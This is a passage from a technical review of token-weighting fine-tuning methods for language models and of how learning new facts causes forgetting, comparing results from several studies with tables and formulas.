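Under DFT, a moderately hard token takes about four times as long to learn as under standard fine-tuning. A very hard one takes over a hundred times as long, so a run of a few passes through the data would probably end before the model learned it. Updating the weight makes learning such a token about eight times faster than keeping the weight fixed, but this is still far too slow.

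The reason is that DFT treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient of −*p* ln *p* is −*p* · (1/*p*)∇*p*, or −∇*p*. DFT therefore raises the probability itself, whereas standard fine-tuning raises its logarithm. The push on the token's score is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and equally small at 0.9 and 0.1.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues derive DFT from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and earns rewards. They rewrite standard fine-tuning as reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact match with the reference answer and divides that reward by the answer's probability, so unlikely answers produce very large updates. DFT multiplies by *p*, which cancels the division.

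In real training, an update on one token also changes the model's predictions for others, because they all depend on the same parameters. Lin and colleagues tested this with an extreme version of their method, in which only tokens with a probability above 0.2 contributed to the updates. The share of tokens above that threshold still grew from the first pass through the data to the second. Some hard tokens had become easier to predict because the model had learned the text around them. Learning the surrounding text can help with an unfamiliar phrase in a familiar argument, but not with the birthplace of an invented author, which that text does not reveal.

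TALR's temperature fell substantially during training, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that more tokens had become easy. But a lower temperature also reduces the weight of tokens whose probabilities have not kept up. If a token's probability stays at 0.5 while the temperature drops from 0.5 to 0.1, its weight falls from 0.25 to about 0.001, unless the floor keeps it higher.

### What happened when the hardest tokens were left out

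Wu, Tam and colleagues first observed that models trained on their own correct answers forgot less than models trained on human solutions, and that the models' own answers contained fewer surprising tokens. On MBPP, Llama 3 8B's answers had an average perplexity of 1.16, compared with 4.83 for the human solutions. To test whether the surprising tokens caused the forgetting, the team kept the human solutions but masked those tokens, 20% to 24% of the total. The experiments used LoRA, and GSM8K was one of the old benchmarks.

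| Model and target task | Target: before | Target: standard | Target: STM | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: standard | GSM8K: STM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 59.3 | 57.9 | 61.1 | 72.6 | 18.5 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 31.4 | 25.8 | 33.4 | 72.6 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 51.1 | 40.0 | 51.1 | 58.5 | 19.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 28.1 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 55.4 |

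Standard fine-tuning made both models worse even at the tasks on which they trained. Masking avoided that and nearly all the forgetting.

The controls on Gemma and MBPP are the most valuable part of the study. They vary which tokens the mask removes and leave the text and model unchanged. The figures below are changes relative to the score before training, so a drop from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

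| Tokens removed | Change on target task | Average change on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25.2% | −38.2% |
| Random 25% | −15.6% | −8.6% |
| Easiest 25% | −18.7% | −7.9% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −11.4% | −2.9% |
| Perplexity above 10 (15%) | −10.4% | −0.7% |
| Perplexity above 2.5 (24%) | 0.0% | +0.4% |

Removing the hardest 6% of tokens protected the old tasks better than removing a random quarter of them. This is direct evidence that a few very hard tokens cause much of the forgetting, at least for this model and these programming solutions. But removing any quarter of the tokens, even the easiest, prevented most of the forgetting, which hardness alone would not explain. The runs also seem noisy, since the study gives the loss on the target task as 15.5%, 21.8% and 25.2% in different places for what appears to be the same baseline.

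The evidence that masking lets a model learn is much weaker. On MBPP, Gemma scored the same after STM as before training. Llama gained 1.9 points, or seven of the 378 test problems. In another run, the team added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, and the reported change in the model's parameters was zero. That run still scored about five problems above the starting point, so a gain of seven is weak evidence of learning.

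STM also changed Llama's parameters much less than training on all the tokens did. The change had a length of 0.55, compared with 17.75. Standard fine-tuning can also cause little forgetting if the learning rate is low enough. When Wu, Tam and colleagues lowered the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, Llama's forgetting fell from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its target score ended 1.3% above the original.

The team also trained on all the tokens with dropout and weight decay, two common ways to restrain training, at settings that kept the change in parameters about as small as STM's. Those models still lost between 3.5% and 11.2% on the old tasks, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size. The hard tokens seem to push the parameters in a harmful direction.

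### Gains on reasoning, losses on facts

The strongest results for giving hard tokens less weight in training come from DFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 competition-style mathematics problems with worked solutions, then averaged each model's scores on five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after standard fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT. DFT also beat standard fine-tuning on the other four models. On the programming test HumanEval, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 67.7%, while standard fine-tuning lowered it to 54.9%.

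In these experiments, the team tested the target skill and closely related ones but did not measure forgetting. They used one learning rate per model, in most cases 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the higher of the two rates that Lin and colleagues tested. A lower rate might have helped standard fine-tuning, which left several models scoring worse on the hardest contest problems than before training.

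DFT's ablation seems to contradict FLOW's. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 31.6% when DFT weighted each token separately, but only 17.2% with one weight for each whole solution, the geometric mean of the solution's token probabilities. That mean equals exp(−average loss), which is FLOW's weight at a temperature of 1, except that DFT computes it with the current model.

In both studies, weighting whole answers scored 0.8 points below standard fine-tuning. Weighting individual tokens scored 13.6 points above it in one study and nearly 40 points below it in the other. Part of the reason is probably the temperature, since DFT leaves a token with a probability of 0.5 half its weight, while FLOW's median rule can leave it almost none. The starting models also differ, since Qwen2.5-Math specialises in mathematics and Gemma 2 2B does not. Nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

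DFT clearly depends on what a model already knows. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also tried it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people have asked and Wikipedia can answer. Standard fine-tuning raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT reinforces what the model already believes, and they advise against using it to teach facts or subjects that the training data barely covers. Their analysis of mathematics is consistent with this. DFT raised the probability of some training tokens and lowered that of others, and the least probable tokens were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". A model can solve equations without copying an author's connecting words, but a factual answer often consists of a name or a date.

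Medical calculation lies between the two. Lin and colleagues trained three models on MedCalc, in which a model reads a patient note and works out a figure such as a risk score. Across six model variants, the median training token already had a probability near 1, although the models did poorly on the task. The few hard tokens often carried clinical content. One was the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg", which a model must get right to calculate the correct dose. The table shows averages over the three models. The old benchmarks are IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

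| Method | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Old benchmarks | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | Old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.8 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| FLOW | 55.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 69.2 |
| TALR | 54.2 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 71.7 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR scores 1.7 points lower than standard fine-tuning on MedCalc but 12 points higher on the old benchmarks. At the lower rate, it scores 3.3 points lower on MedCalc and 2.5 higher on the old benchmarks, and on Qwen3-4B it loses 6 points for almost no benefit. The learning rate matters more than TALR's weights. Standard fine-tuning at the lower rate scores within a point of TALR at the higher rate on MedCalc and 19 points higher on the old benchmarks. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the rate first and adding TALR only if the balance is still unsatisfactory.

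The original results and the later losses are therefore compatible. STM and DFT made their gains in mathematics and programming, where the starting models could already do part of the work and many hard tokens may have reflected only differences in wording. In the later tests on invented authors, the hard tokens were the new facts the model had to learn. Differences in tuning probably widened the gap, but they may not explain all of it, since the Natural Questions result came from DFT's inventors.

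### Separating doubt from contradiction

The entropy weights of Diao and colleagues can separate a token that the model is unsure about from one that contradicts a confident prediction, which weights based on *p* alone cannot do. The table compares the entropy weights with DFT's, first with all the remaining probability on one other token and then with it split equally among 19 other tokens.

| Probability of the correct token | DFT | Entropy weight, one rival | Entropy weight, 19 rivals |
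|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.98 |

Entropy weighting keeps almost the full weight on a new name that the model cannot guess, whereas DFT would cut that weight to a thousandth. It also gives easy tokens less weight, so it loses the stabilizing effect that FLOW gets from examples the base model handles well.

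The distinction does seem to recover accuracy on reasoning tasks. Diao and colleagues report that entropy weighting matches standard fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine and tool use, with much less forgetting, whereas DFT fell short of standard fine-tuning in their mathematics tests. Prashant and colleagues did not include entropy weighting in their tests on invented authors, so it is unknown whether it also recovers accuracy on new facts. It should help where the model's predictions are uncertain, but not with corrections to confident predictions, because entropy weighting is designed to suppress such corrections.

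*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most weight to tokens that the base model predicts with medium confidence, and less to familiar or very unlikely ones. The paper reports better results than standard fine-tuning and probability-based weighting in mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning, along with better retention. The method still gives less weight to the least likely tokens, so it would probably have the same problem with invented biographies.

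None of these weights can undo a harmful change to the model. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) shows that DFT, entropy weighting and a related method called ProFit all multiply a token's gradient by a number that is zero or positive, which can only slow or speed up what the model learns from that token. The paper proposes SCALE, which trains a LoRA adapter on every token at full weight and then freezes it. Small gates, guided by entropy, then scale the adapter's effect for each token. The scale can range from below zero, which reverses the adapter's change, to above one, which exaggerates it. With three Qwen models, SCALE did better than standard fine-tuning and strong token-weighting methods in tests of mathematics, programming and retention of old abilities.

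## Experiments that teach new facts and check what else changes

Masking a text's hardest tokens doesn't show whether they were new facts or merely unusual wording. In studies of factual knowledge, researchers remove much of this ambiguity by asking the base model each question before fine-tuning, sorting the training examples by whether its answers are right, and following each group through training.

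### Sorting facts by what the base model knows

Much of this work builds on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to answer short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. They gave the base model ten prompts per question, each with four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to sort each fact into one of four groups.

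| Group | How the base model answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is right under all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is right under some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Its most probable answer is never right, but a random answer sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

The sorting uses the model's answers instead of the loss, but the two are related. If the right answer never appears in 170 attempts, the model almost certainly gives it a low probability, which means a high loss.

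Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained on each for up to 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised every answer. The test questions concerned facts outside the training set, so the test score reflects how well the model still retrieves what it learned in its original training. Accuracy on separate validation questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell. One formula describes the pattern across all the training sets:

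$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and the two numerators count the known and unknown examples that the model answers correctly at that point in training. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation. For a training set that is half unknown, it predicts that memorising all the unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. In that experiment accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

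Performance also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, memorising where unfamiliar places are can apparently make a model worse at naming founders.

### What early stopping saves and costs

Accuracy on the best-known facts can fall much more than average accuracy does. The next table shows test accuracy after training on only unknown facts and after training on the natural mixture of all four groups. "Early" means when accuracy on the validation questions peaks, and "late" means after 50 passes through the training data.

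| Test questions | Unknown only, early | Unknown only, late | Natural mixture, early | Natural mixture, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 | 43.5 | 41.8 |

Stopping early saved 40 points on the highly known questions when every training fact was unknown, and 2.5 points with the natural mixture. But by then the model hadn't learned most of the new facts. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to answer in a certain format. It does matter to a company that fine-tunes a model to teach it about the company's products, because early stopping prevents the harm largely by keeping the model from learning those facts.

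Gekhman and colleagues also removed the unknown examples. This barely changed test accuracy at the early stopping point and prevented most of the decline after 50 passes. But the test questions don't cover the training facts, so test accuracy doesn't measure whether the model learned them, and leaving out the hard examples can only look harmless or helpful.

A third remedy replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and this accuracy held through 50 passes. But at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary training on the same data.

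### What later studies confirmed and revised

Those experiments used a single model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the core test on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. On the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below controls trained only on known facts. The controls stayed at 95–97% for all three models, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell more on facts the base model knew less securely. On the smallest model, it fell from about 64% to 43% for the "maybe known" group.

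The harm from new facts depends on more than their overall share of the training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes: birth year, death year, university and subject studied. They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B extra training on some of these people, which made them "known", and then fine-tuned it on questions about the attributes. When the questions about one attribute concerned only unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, even though the other three attributes contained only known facts. Performance declined slowly if known examples of the same attribute stayed in the data, until the unknown ones dominated, but without any known examples even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. The same experiments on real questions from Wikidata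 gave consistent results.

That matters for ordinary use because a company's internal product codes or staff names would often form a category with no known examples. Dang and colleagues found that adding a small amount of known material near the end of training substantially reduced the errors.

Short questions with one-word answers are a narrow kind of fine-tuning, and in *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) instead used 3,468 real instruction examples with long answers, written by volunteers. They split each answer into single claims, had another model write five questions about each claim, and sampled two answers per question from the base model, Qwen3-4B. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. About 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge passed. They then rewrote the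 training answers to leave out the factual claims that failed.

When the resulting model wrote biographies of 500 real people, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. By a rough calculation from those figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. A user who wants few false statements would prefer this result. Removing the unknown claims made the model more cautious, but there is no sign that it made the model better informed.

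### Why new facts damage old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies to observe how they learn facts. The models learned in three phases. They first picked up which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Their performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they learned facts about individuals. During the flat phase, the models were forming the attention patterns that link a person's name to the place in the sentence where the answer belongs. When the researchers gave a new model the finished attention patterns from an earlier one, the flat phase disappeared.

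When the model became able to recall facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though it was less confident about them than about the familiar people. This is a difficulty for the entropy weighting of Diao and colleagues. If a model starts with a confident wrong guess about an unfamiliar person's birthplace, the method treats the new fact as a contradiction and gives it a low weight.

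Zucchet and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters only on biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the earlier people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies from the original training reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse. In the PaLM 2 experiment, by contrast, accuracy on highly known facts was 95.6% at the early stopping point even after training on unknown facts alone. Because the biography model was small and narrowly trained, the PaLM 2 result is probably more relevant to fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

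The two groups agree more on where the damage occurs. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the collapse in a toy network with no attention. They therefore attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, which work like a table of stored associations. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers gave almost exactly the same learning and forgetting as training the whole model. Dang and colleagues, however, report that a model pays less attention to the names in a question after it trains on unknown facts. The groups used different models and measurements, and the disagreement is unresolved.

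The harm from teaching a model a new fact depends on more than the fact's novelty. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every fact of both kinds. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out real facts by 39 points, and the random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts and two intermediate kinds of name added, the drops were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and were larger for names that the base model represented as more similar to real cities.

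A simplified model of memory accounts for this. Suppose a network stores each fact by linking an internal vector *k* for the subject to a vector *u* for the answer. After one small gradient step on a new fact with subject *j* and answer *a*, the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* changes by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\big[u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big]\,\big[k_j\cdot k_h\big],$$

where *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The factor in the first brackets is the size of the push towards the new answer. It shrinks as the model comes to predict *a*, so it reflects how hard the example is. The factor in the second brackets is the overlap between the two subjects, and it determines which old facts receive the push. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes "Greece" a stronger answer for Milan, while the random identifier overlaps too little with Milan to matter.

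The overlap plays the same role as the angle between tasks in the linear analysis by Evron and colleagues, and the base model's loss measures neither. FLOW and masking would therefore tend to limit the learning of a harmless new fact as much as that of an equally difficult harmful one.

### How a single new fact spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied the same leakage one text at a time. They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain truths to nonsense, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One text, a fantasy about hurricanes, associates joy with the colour vermilion. They added a single text to 20–40 consecutive batches of ordinary training, then tested the model on unrelated sentences about the same theme. After training on the hurricane text,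 the model began to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

The spread is the keyword's probability in sentences on the same theme after training, divided by its probability there before. Of eight properties of the text measurable before training, the keyword's probability in its own sentence predicted the spread best, better than the average loss on the whole text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand before training (a loss of 6.9) spread to the other sentences, while those above it spread very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it appeared after only three presentations spaced 20 batches apart. The effect was much weaker on sentences about other themes.

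This is good evidence that very hard tokens disturb other answers. The ratio can exaggerate the practical effect, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold increase but the keyword would still rarely appear. But Sun and colleagues confirmed that higher scores went with more frequent use of the keyword.

Rewording the texts so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising one reduced the spread. It raised the keyword's probability before any training on it, so the fact was less surprising but kept its full weight in training. For the 48 texts that had spread most, rewording cut the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Because these texts were chosen as the worst cases, some of the improvement could be a return towards the average. However, two other kinds of rewriting reduced the spread less, which suggests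 that most of the effect is real.

A stranger remedy was to discard the largest 8% of the parameter changes. In PaLM 2 this cut the spread by a median of 96% and left memory of the text largely intact. Sun and colleagues could not explain why this works, or why surprise predicts spread. Texts that were memorised more strongly also spread more in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

### Truthfulness and calibration after learning biographies

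Prashant and colleagues used TruthfulQA and HaluEval to look for wider side effects of learning facts about their 200 invented authors. In TruthfulQA, a model must choose a true answer over a popular misconception. In HaluEval, it sees a correct and a fabricated answer to the same question and must identify the fabricated one. To measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, they asked Qwen3-4B to state its confidence in each TruthfulQA answer. They then computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The table shows changes from the base model, with the Brier score multiplied by 100, and a higher Brier score is worse.

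| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| FLOW | −11.7 | −8.2 | +12.8 |
| DFT | −4.9 | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| TALR | −5.4 | +5.1 | +12.7 |
| STM | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| L2 penalty | −12.0 | −1.2 | +13.6 |
| LoRA | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| WiSE-FT | −19.9 | −7.8 | +17.5 |
| FINCH | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

The three token methods avoided much of the damage but learned little from the biographies. FLOW kept about 80% of the learning and 84–87% of the damage, reducing both by similar proportions. FINCH, which slows training when the loss is high, learned as much as standard fine-tuning and dropped only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA. So most of standard fine-tuning's drop on TruthfulQA could be avoided without learning less, at least on this one model.

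The calibration figures partly reflect lost accuracy. If a model claimed 90% confidence in everything, each point of lost accuracy would raise the scaled Brier score by 0.8. The 13.9-point drop in accuracy under standard fine-tuning would then account for about 11 points of its 14.7-point rise in Brier score. Lost accuracy would account for only about 2 of the 9.1 points for FINCH and 4 of the 12.7 for TALR. Under those two methods, the model mostly kept its ability to pick true answers, but its stated confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were true.

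The L2 penalty nearly eliminated the loss on HaluEval but barely reduced it on TruthfulQA. When Prashant and colleagues trained on chemistry and Galician instead of biographies, the token methods' HaluEval gains only partly carried over, so the biography results may overstate them.

### What planted facts can and cannot test

Invented facts make clean tests because the base model cannot have seen them, their labels are correct by construction, and they cannot be inferred from other examples. These features also make them unlike most fine-tuning data, in which a model can often learn a hard example from easier related ones, and some hard examples are errors it should ignore. Tests on invented facts therefore show the worst case for methods that limit learning from hard examples.

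How researchers invent the facts also affects the result. Gekhman and colleagues chose real facts because they worried that invented ones might behave differently. The Bergadena experiment supports their concern, since changing only the style of the names raised forgetting from almost nothing to 39 points.

The form of the training answers can also affect how much else changes. *MixSD* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-4B learned facts about a small invented world through bare questions and answers. Standard fine-tuning taught it all the facts but lowered its average on five general benchmarks from 82.6% to 43.2%. Its score on GSM8K word problems fell from 92.6% to 23.4%, while its programming score hardly changed. One likely reason is that short training answers discouraged the model from writing out its working. When the base model was given each fact and wrote the training answers in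 its own style, recall was 99% and the benchmark average was 76.4%. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same change increased the damage, so answer style can't be the whole explanation.

Real instruction data seem to do less harm than planted facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 15,000 general instructions, some of which contained facts. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 15 points in the controlled test, and only 2.6 points below its starting value. Planted facts are a fair stand-in for teaching a model a catalogue or a staff directory, but much less so for teaching it to write code or summarise contracts.

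### Accuracy by difficulty

No published study appears to group target-task examples by the base model's loss and compare accuracy in each group under protected and unprotected training. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of FLOW's drop in target-task accuracy comes from the hardest examples.

Kaplan and colleagues provide the closest substitute. They sort facts by the base model's answers and protect old knowledge by training only some of the layers. The table shows accuracy for their smallest model.

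| Layers trained | Known facts in the training set | New facts in the training set | Known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers ("gate" and "up") | 97.7% | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Another part ("down") | 95.6% | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers lowers accuracy by 4 points on the easy facts and 94 on the new ones, so in this case almost all of the drop falls on the hardest examples. But freezing layers is a different kind of protection from weighting by loss, and one method in the same study was an exception to the pattern. Penalising the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself let it learn the new facts to within 1.5 points of standard fine-tuning and keep 91% accuracy on the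 held-out ones. Penalties on the distance between parameters, LoRA and weight decay all left accuracy on the held-out facts between 78% and 84%.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) does group examples by the base model's loss, but it measures forgetting. After an instruction-tuned version of the open model OLMo-2-7B was trained further on chemistry text, its loss on 50,000 of the earlier instruction examples rose most for those on which the original base model had the highest loss. Among examples that the model handled equally well just before the chemistry training, those familiar to the base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. Hard examples therefore seem more likely to be forgotten in a second round of fine-tuning, even after the model has learned them in the first.

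Filling the gap would require few new tools. FLOW already computes the base model's loss on every training example, so the examples could be sorted by loss without running the model again. For facts, the test would have to use questions that reword the training examples, as the biography test does. For mathematics or programming, it would have to use unseen problems, grouped by the base model's loss on their reference solutions.

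## Trade-off curves across settings, training length and model size

Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods report two scores per method, one for the new task and one for the old benchmarks. If a method learns less and forgets less than standard fine-tuning, those scores can't show whether it improves the trade-off, because standard fine-tuning might reach the same scores with a lower learning rate or fewer steps. Running every method at several settings gives each one a curve, so readers can compare methods at equal learning.

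Suppose standard fine-tuning, run at four learning rates, and a weighting method, run at four temperatures, give these results.

| Accuracy on the new task | Points lost on old benchmarks, standard | Points lost on old benchmarks, weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 85% | 10 | 20 |

The curves for standard fine-tuning and weighting cross at about 75% accuracy, so weighting is better if 70% is enough but worse if 80% is needed. Reporting only standard fine-tuning at 85% and weighting at 70% would hide this crossing and show only that weighting gives up 15 points of accuracy to reduce forgetting by 6 points. If a third method reached 70% with 6 points of forgetting, it would look protective next to standard fine-tuning at 85%. But standard fine-tuning gets the same two scores at a lower learning rate, so the method would add nothing.

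Trade-off curves can also mislead when one method gets more runs than another. If each score has a random error of a point or two, the best of twenty runs will tend to look better than the best of four, even if the methods are equally good.

### Sweeps of temperature and averaging

One pair of scores per method is enough to compare two methods when one scores higher on both the new task and the old one. After fine-tuning on Stanford Cars, a ResNet-50 trained with FLOW scored 74.6% on cars and 72.6% on ImageNet, while WiSE-FT with an equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights scored 62.9% and 8.6%. The L2 penalty scored 89.4% on cars but only 14.3% on ImageNet, so comparing it with FLOW requires trade-off curves.

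Sanyal and colleagues drew a trade-off curve for this dataset. They set FLOW's temperature at the 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th percentiles of the base model's losses (the 50th, the median, is their usual choice) and ran the other methods at several settings each. They also trained on random subsets containing 10% to 50% of the images. Training on a small random subset limits how far the model moves without regard to difficulty, so this comparison tests whether FLOW's preference for easy examples matters. FLOW clearly outperformed both the subsets and the other methods.

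The temperature sweep stops at the median, so it covers only the more protective half of FLOW's range. Higher temperatures would move FLOW towards standard fine-tuning and might recover some of the 15 points it loses on cars, but the sweep doesn't show how much ImageNet accuracy would be lost. The random subsets are also a weak baseline. The dataset has about 83 images per car model, including the test images, so a 10% subset leaves at most eight per model for training. A better control would keep all the images and randomly shuffle FLOW's weights among them.

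The other sweep covers Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics. WiSE-FT averages two models using a coefficient that can run from 0 (one model alone) to 1 (the other alone). Each new point on the curve takes little compute because it needs only another average and no further training. Averaging the base model with a FLOW model gave better results than averaging it with a standard fine-tuned one.

This is partly what we would expect from the endpoints. Both curves start from the same base model. At the other end, the FLOW model keeps far more of the programming skill and is less than a point worse at mathematics. Standard fine-tuning could be the better choice only for a user who needs that small advantage in mathematics.

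Choosing a point on a trade-off curve is harder than drawing the curve. Sanyal and colleagues fixed the coefficient at one half in their main tests because someone without the old data cannot tune it. Public benchmarks can partly replace that data, but only for the abilities they test.

### A line that relates learning to forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, asked whether early stopping or training fewer parameters moves a model off its trade-off curve. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, where a higher rank means more trained parameters. He trained on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with worked answers, and on 100 news articles published in September 2023, after the model was trained.

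He measured forgetting by scoring the fine-tuned model on Wikipedia text, using the base model's predictions as the correct answers. Benchmark accuracy can miss changes that this measure detects. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as the base model on 67.2% of them.

Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

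$$\text{forgetting} \approx s - c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

On OpenOrca, *s* is 2.05 and *c* is 1.73, so each 0.1 reduction in the new loss adds about 0.17 to forgetting. On the news articles, *s* is 3.13 and *c* is 1.06. The line accounts for 95% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97% on the news articles. Runs of every rank and length lie close to the same line, so on these data stopping early or choosing a lower rank only moved the model along it.

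He also fitted forgetting directly to the number of trained parameters *P* and the number of steps *N*:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx k - m\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

For OpenOrca, the constants are roughly *k* = 0.99, *m* = 0.0035, *a* = 388,000, *b* = 23.6, α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69. The formula gives these values for the smallest and largest ranks.

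| | 50 steps | 260 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 (20 million parameters) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Rank 256 (640 million parameters) | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The base model already scores above zero on this measure, so only differences between scores matter. Training about five times longer at rank 8 adds 0.16 to the score, while training 32 times as many parameters for 260 steps adds less than 0.05. Reducing the rank therefore does little to prevent forgetting. Fine-tuning weakened the model's safety training even at rank 8, where forgetting was lowest. The base model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the news model refused 24, and the OpenOrca model refused 16.

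Kalajdzievski then checked the OpenOrca line on other ways of fine-tuning. It still predicted forgetting for LoRA at ranks of 1,000 and 2,500, for LoRA on the attention layers alone and for full fine-tuning. But training only the top three layers caused more forgetting than the line predicted, as did IA3, a method that trains about a million parameters. The trade-off can therefore differ between methods. Across all these runs the line explained 19% of the variation, while the formula with *P* and *N* explained 87%. None of the methods he tested weighted examples by difficulty. The new loss on the horizontal axis is an average, so two models at the same point on the line may have learned different examples.

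A later study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), looks for similar laws when all the parameters are trained and some of the original training data is mixed in. Mixing in the original data is called replay, and many practitioners cannot use it.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

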